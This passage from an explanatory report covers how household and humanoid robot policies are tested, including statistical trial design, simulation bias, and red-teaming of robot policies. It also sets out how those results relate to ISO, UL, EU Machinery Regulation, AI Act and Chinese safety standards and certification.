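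With a limit of 100 trials, this selection method usually matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Liao and colleagues had already tested every combination of conditions, so they could simulate the selection from the recorded results and check its predictions against them. The scores measured task progress, but the same procedure could use contact force.

Other researchers look specifically for failures, a practice known as *red teaming*. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail, and confirms some of them on real robots. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits recorded camera images, for example by adding a rubbish bin, to predict without running the robot which changes will make a policy fail.

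The rate of harm in scenes chosen to be dangerous is not the rate in ordinary use. To get from one to the other, testers need to know how often the hazard occurs:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard})$$

Staging a rare hazard on purpose can take far fewer trials than waiting for it to occur. Suppose a child's hand enters the robot's workspace in 1 of every 1,000 jobs. Testers could run 300 trials with a dummy hand in the way. If the robot never hits the dummy, then at 95% confidence it would hit the dummy in fewer than 1% of such trials, which implies hitting a hand in fewer than 1 in 100,000 jobs overall. Random testing would need about 300,000 trials to show the same. The calculation depends on a good estimate of how often hands appear and on a dummy that looks and moves enough like a real hand. It also covers only hazards that somebody has thought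 of, so varied trials in real homes are still necessary to discover others.

### Combining simulation with a few real trials

Simulated trials are cheap but biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the bias with a small number of paired trials, in which the real robot and the simulator face the same object and starting position. In its simplest form, the estimate is

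$$\text{estimate} = \text{average simulated score} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the pairs}$$

If a policy scores 70% in simulation and does 8 points worse on the real robot in the paired trials, its estimated real-world score is 62%. The confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty in both the simulated score and the 8-point difference. More simulation reduces only the uncertainty in the simulated score.

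The researchers tested a policy that picks up objects, using 60 real objects with simulated copies and up to 700 more objects only in simulation. Adding the simulated results narrowed the confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points, which reduced the number of real tests needed by more than 25%. For a fine-tuned π0, the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the real and simulated scores were no longer correlated, and simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

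Rare harm is a much harder case. Suppose no harmful event occurs in the simulator or in 60 paired real trials. The measured bias is zero, but the real robot could still do harm in up to 4.9% of trials (the zero-event bound for 60 trials) in ways the simulator misses. A million more simulated trials would not lower this figure. Testers would need separate evidence that the simulator reproduces the particular harm, such as measurements showing that simulated and real contact forces agree when the arm hits a dummy hand.

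## How test results relate to safety standards and approval

A manufacturer that wants to sell a household robot has to show that the whole machine is safe for its intended use. A high leaderboard ranking does little to show this, because it is usually based on how often a policy completes its tasks on someone else's robot. But lawmakers and standards committees are still working out how to treat robots that learn, and the testing networks' thousands of recordings of such robots at work could help them.

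### Certificates and leaderboard entries

In *certification*, a competent, independent body confirms that a defined product meets stated requirements. Suppose a certifier approves a robot that carries mugs around a home. The certificate lists the model, the standard and usually the permitted conditions of use. If the manufacturer later fits a stronger arm, the certificate does not cover the new version until the certifier has reviewed the change.

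A leaderboard entry usually identifies a policy rather than a whole robot system. In RoboColosseum alone, π0.5 ran on four robot types, from a small arm to a walking humanoid, and a mistake that is harmless on the small arm may be dangerous on the humanoid. ManipulationNet's entries are closer to a certified product because they cover the whole system. A leaderboard also has no pass mark, so a policy can rank first while failing most of its trials, as the leader on RoboDojo's real robots did in July 2026.

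In the European Union, the manufacturers of most machines assess them in-house, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. The law requires an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, only for certain categories, so a CE marking on a robot is often based on the manufacturer's own assessment. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects that being able to self-assess will reassure makers of lower-risk machines.

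### The rules in late 2026

Standards are technical documents that experts from companies, governments and research institutes agree on. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In the EU, a machine that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has formally listed, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
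|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those for personal use | 2014 edition, with its replacement a final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Legged and other self-balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in North America | Published |
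| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, for machinery | AI that affects a machine's safety | Due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Abilities of humanoid robots, and a simulated test platform | In force from 1 April 2027 |

The new ISO 10218 is the standard's first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). It now includes the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, which were previously in a separate document, according to The Robot Report. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* also lists new robot classes, with safety requirements and test methods for each, and cybersecurity requirements.

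Home robots come under ISO 13482 instead. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, says the new edition takes account of physical contact between people and robots. ISS's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, dates the final draft to July 2025, and the draft was still awaiting approval eleven months later. In North America, UL 3300 covers many of the same products and sets requirements for hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts.

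Walking robots have no ISO safety standard of their own yet. According to ISO's proposal for one, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial sites. The supplier Novanta, which is helping to write the new standard, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. ISO's draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so the finished standard won't apply to humanoids in homes.

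IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without effort. This matters because the usual response to a fault is to cut the power, and a humanoid without power may fall on someone. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide that had checked five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published.

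### The EU's change of course on AI in machines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. AI that affects a machine's safety was also due to come directly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, until the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation has been the main framework for such AI since the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

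The Commission now has to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and reporting serious incidents. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the change was contentious. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to two years of uncertainty and argue that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record that would explain why. EUROGIP answers part of this concern by noting that the Machinery Regulation's basic safety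 requirements apply in full throughout this period. A forklift that fails to brake for people would break those requirements with or without an AI rule. The missing record is a better example of what workers could lack until 2028, since record-keeping is one of the duties still to be transferred.

### What the maker of a household robot has to show

A company that wants to sell a wheeled, one-armed robot for fetching and carrying mugs would have to do roughly the following.

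1. *Establish which law applies.* The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. That exclusion suits a robot vacuum cleaner. Whether it also fits a machine with a strong arm and many possible jobs is less obvious, so the steps below assume that the Machinery Regulation applies.
2. *Define the intended use and the misuse that the company can foresee.* Adults may use the robot on flat floors, for example, but a child may also hang from its arm.
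3. *List the hazards and reduce them.* The company should first design hazards out, for example with rounded edges and a weaker motor. It then adds protective devices, and only after that relies on warnings.
4. *Test the protective measures.* The company measures how hard the arm presses on a force sensor, how far the robot travels after a stop command and whether it tips over when pushed. Electrical and battery tests come on top.
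5. *Document and declare.* The company compiles technical documentation and instructions, follows the assessment procedure for its category, signs the declaration and attaches the CE marking. The annexes that EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists for the Regulation range from the manufacturer's own production control to examination of a sample by a notified body.

Most of this work does not involve the policy. The robot counts as machinery even if it leaves the factory without the software for its particular job, as long as uploading that software is the only step missing.

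### A separate system for force and speed

Engineers usually make an unpredictable program safe by putting something predictable between it and the motors. In the mug robot, a small safety controller reads the speed and torque of every joint and cuts the power if either exceeds a limit, which the policy cannot change. Lower speed also helps a great deal, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A 60-kilogram robot has 30 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second but only 7.5 at half that speed.

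Engineers rate such controllers by how rarely they fail dangerously. A common target, *performance level d* in the standard ISO 13849, is less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Trials alone could hardly demonstrate this. By the zero-event bound, the company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to 342 robots running day and night for a year. If each of the 11,398 trials in RoboColosseum's Open Track had lasted a minute, they would total 190 hours.

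The company can calculate the failure rate instead, because the controller consists of parts with known reliability. Suppose it has two channels, either of which can cut the power. Each fails dangerously at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ per hour, and a self-test every $T = 24$ hours finds any failure. A share $\beta = 2\%$ of failures hits both channels at once, for instance through overheating. In simplified form, the rate at which the whole controller fails is

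$$\beta\lambda + \lambda^2 T = 2\times10^{-7} + 2.4\times10^{-9} \approx 2\times10^{-7}\text{ per hour}$$

or about once in five million hours, which meets the target. Nobody can do the same sum for a neural network. Its weights have no individual failure rates, and whether it fails depends mostly on the scene in front of it.

### Where the learned policy fits

The risk of crushed fingers and bruises hardly depends on the policy. A company can test the safety controller with the worst commands a policy could send, so a RoboArena score would add nothing to the result.

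A robot can slowly and gently pour hot tea over a child, or put a plastic bowl on a lit stove, without exceeding any limit on force. In such cases safety depends on what the policy does, and the company has only a few options. It could give the robot a holder that accepts only lidded cups. It could write in the instructions that the robot must not carry hot drinks, but this is a weak safeguard because people will ask it to. Or it could train a model to recognise hot drinks and refuse to carry them.

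If the company chooses the last option, a learned model performs a safety function, and the law may treat the robot differently. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six categories that need an outside assessment, which include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the Machinery Regulation never defines "self-evolving". If the term covers only models that keep learning in the customer's home, a recogniser with frozen weights does not need the outside assessment. If it also covers models trained only before sale, the company has to find a notified body to assess it.

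The answer also affects the AI requirements, because the AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus defines a safety component by its purpose or by the result of its failure. AI used solely for automation or convenience does not count, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The mug policy is for convenience, and with a force limiter and lidded cups, its worst mistakes might endanger nobody. But the same policy could scald someone if it carried open cups of tea. Whether it counts as a safety component therefore depends on the list of hazards, and the company should not assume that a force limiter is enough to exclude it.

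A robot may need a new assessment after its policy is updated, even if the new policy ranks higher. Suppose a hotel buys a robot and replaces its policy with a higher-ranked one from a leaderboard. If the manufacturer did not plan for the change, and it creates a hazard that calls for new protective devices and changes to the safety controls, the European Parliament and Council class it as a *substantial modification*, which requires a new assessment.

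### How test laboratories earn trust

A certifier has to rely on measurements, often from laboratories it does not run. Two international standards help it decide which laboratories to trust.

ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory needs trained staff, checked methods, calibrated equipment and protection from commercial pressure, and it has to know how uncertain its results are. An accreditation body sends assessors to check these requirements, then accredits the laboratory for particular tests, so accreditation for battery tests is no evidence that a laboratory can measure the force of a robot arm.

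ISO/IEC 17043 is for the organisers of *proficiency tests*, in which many laboratories measure the same item and compare results. The organiser gives each laboratory a score

$$z = \frac{x - X}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $X$ is the agreed value and $\sigma$ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. One beyond 3 in either direction is a reason to find out what went wrong.

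A robot network could organise such a round by sending the same frozen policy to every site. Suppose the agreed success rate is 60% and the acceptable spread is five percentage points. A site that measures 48% would then score −2.4. With 25 trials per site, 31% of faultless sites would score ±2 or further from zero by chance. With 600 trials, the chance variation falls to two percentage points and the score becomes informative. Those 600 trials would take a site about 11 hours at RoboDojo's pace and about 41 hours at NVIDIA's manual pace, which is feasible once or twice a year.

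| Feature of ordinary laboratories | Nearest equivalent in robot testing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for named tests | None reported by the networks | An outside check of competence |
| Written, validated methods | RoboColosseum's task cards, ManipulationNet's protocols | Evidence that the task represents ordinary use |
| Calibrated equipment | VLA-REPLICA's joint calibration, ManipulationNet's machined pegs | Calibration traceable to national standards |
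| Stated uncertainty | Standard errors and confidence intervals | An estimate of variation between sites |
| Impartiality | Blind pairs, and RoboDojo's ban on company funding of tests | Separation between hosts and developers of policies |
| Comparison between laboratories | VLA-REPLICA's rebuilt stand, RoboColosseum's split halves | Regular rounds with independent laboratories |
| Complaints | RoboDojo's videos and appeals | An appeal to someone outside the network |

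The networks are more open than ordinary test laboratories. Anyone can watch RoboDojo's scored trials, whereas an ordinary test report normally belongs to the client who paid for it. The networks are weakest at comparing results between laboratories. VLA-REPLICA's test of a second stand comes closest to a proficiency round, but the same researchers ran the trials on both stands.

ManipulationNet is the closest to a formal testing scheme because it uses identical kits, registered attempts and central judges. Two of its authors, Kimble and Seney, work at NIST, and a third, Prather, works at ASTM International, which publishes technical standards. Their involvement probably explains some of the resemblance, but it does not mean that either organisation has adopted the tests as a standard or accepts the scores as proof of safety.

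### Public test facilities

Some governments pay for places where companies can test robots before selling them. The EU co-funds four groups of *testing and experimentation facilities*, for manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. The manufacturing group, AI-MATTERS, lets companies test robots and AI under realistic factory conditions in several countries. A company can include the results in its technical documentation, but they are not a certificate of conformity. If the law requires a notified body, that body would still have to do its own assessment.

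China's national robot test centres can also certify robots under a voluntary mark called CR, for "China Robot". A CR certificate covers a particular robot model and the standards used to test it. Like other product certificates, it doesn't rank policies or estimate how well the robot will perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

China's new humanoid standards come closer to what the networks measure. The State Administration for Market Regulation approved six in 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives some of the figures. A robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for objects that deform or break easily. It should update its joint and posture readings at least 200 times a second. The recommended top speed near people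 is half a metre per second.

How strict a minimum success rate is depends on the number of attempts in the test. If a robot must succeed in at least nine of ten grasps, one with a true success rate of 80% will pass 38% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that its true rate is above 90%, a robot would have to succeed in 29 out of 29 attempts. The choice of objects also matters, because a mug with a handle is easier to hold than a wet glass.

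鄂磊, whose Beijing humanoid robot centre led the drafting of the part on motion control, describes the figures as minimums. The centre also builds robots, and its Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre race at this year's humanoid games. Competitors normally help write standards, as they do the rules of test networks, and committees try to balance their influence by including rival companies, users and public bodies.

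China's industry ministry published a draft plan in August for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan includes common methods for grading what robots can do and a unique identifier for each robot. The identifier could help solve a problem with leaderboards by tying a test result to a particular machine.

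### Whether network results should count towards approval

Chen and colleagues, who developed ManipulationNet, come closest to linking test results to approval. They want it to become a lasting record of which abilities are mature enough for use outside the laboratory, and they hope this will support "trustworthy adoption". In a related argument for standards, 鄂磊 says that logistics companies cannot compare robots today because each maker counts sorted parcels in its own way, and that common tests would give the companies figures they can check.

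Regulators also have a practical reason to use results from many sites. A manufacturer's own tests cover the rooms and objects that its engineers thought of, while RoboColosseum's evaluators have made up thousands of tasks in more than a hundred places, a variety that small companies could not pay for. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology, so several generations of robots may appear before regulators have a perfect test method.

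One argument against basing market approval on these scores is that the trials provide limited evidence of safety. The scores measure completed tasks, and there are far too few trials to rule out rare injuries. The tested version is also often not the one on sale. If market access depended on a score, companies would have a much stronger reason to game it than they do now, when they gain only publicity.

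These objections rule out using a ranking as a pass mark, but they are much weaker against using the trials behind it, which could help with approval in at least three ways.

The recordings can reveal hazards. If several policies in a network tip mugs over when they let go of the handle, a manufacturer can hardly call the same accident unforeseeable, and an assessor can ask what the company has done about it. One video is enough to reveal a hazard, so doubts about sample size and ranking do not apply here.

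Network trials can also support claims about performance. The AI Act's requirements include accuracy and robustness, and Article 15 obliges the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring them. If those requirements come to apply to household robots through the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer will need evidence that its robot works in homes unlike its own test flat. Trials at many independent sites would be good evidence, provided they used the robot on sale and the exact weights installed in it. A hash of the weights, like those ManipulationNet uses for videos, would show which version of a policy produced a result, but only if the host runs the policy or can verify what the submitter runs.

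Finally, the data could influence which robots need an outside assessment. When the Commission reviews the categories in the Machinery Regulation, it has to consider known accidents, serious "close calls" and any other relevant information. It can make outside assessment compulsory for a category of machine that presents a serious risk if the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain. Household robots with learned policies seem to fit this description. A network that published its safety stops, with the reason for each, would give the Commission better evidence than manufacturers' assurances.
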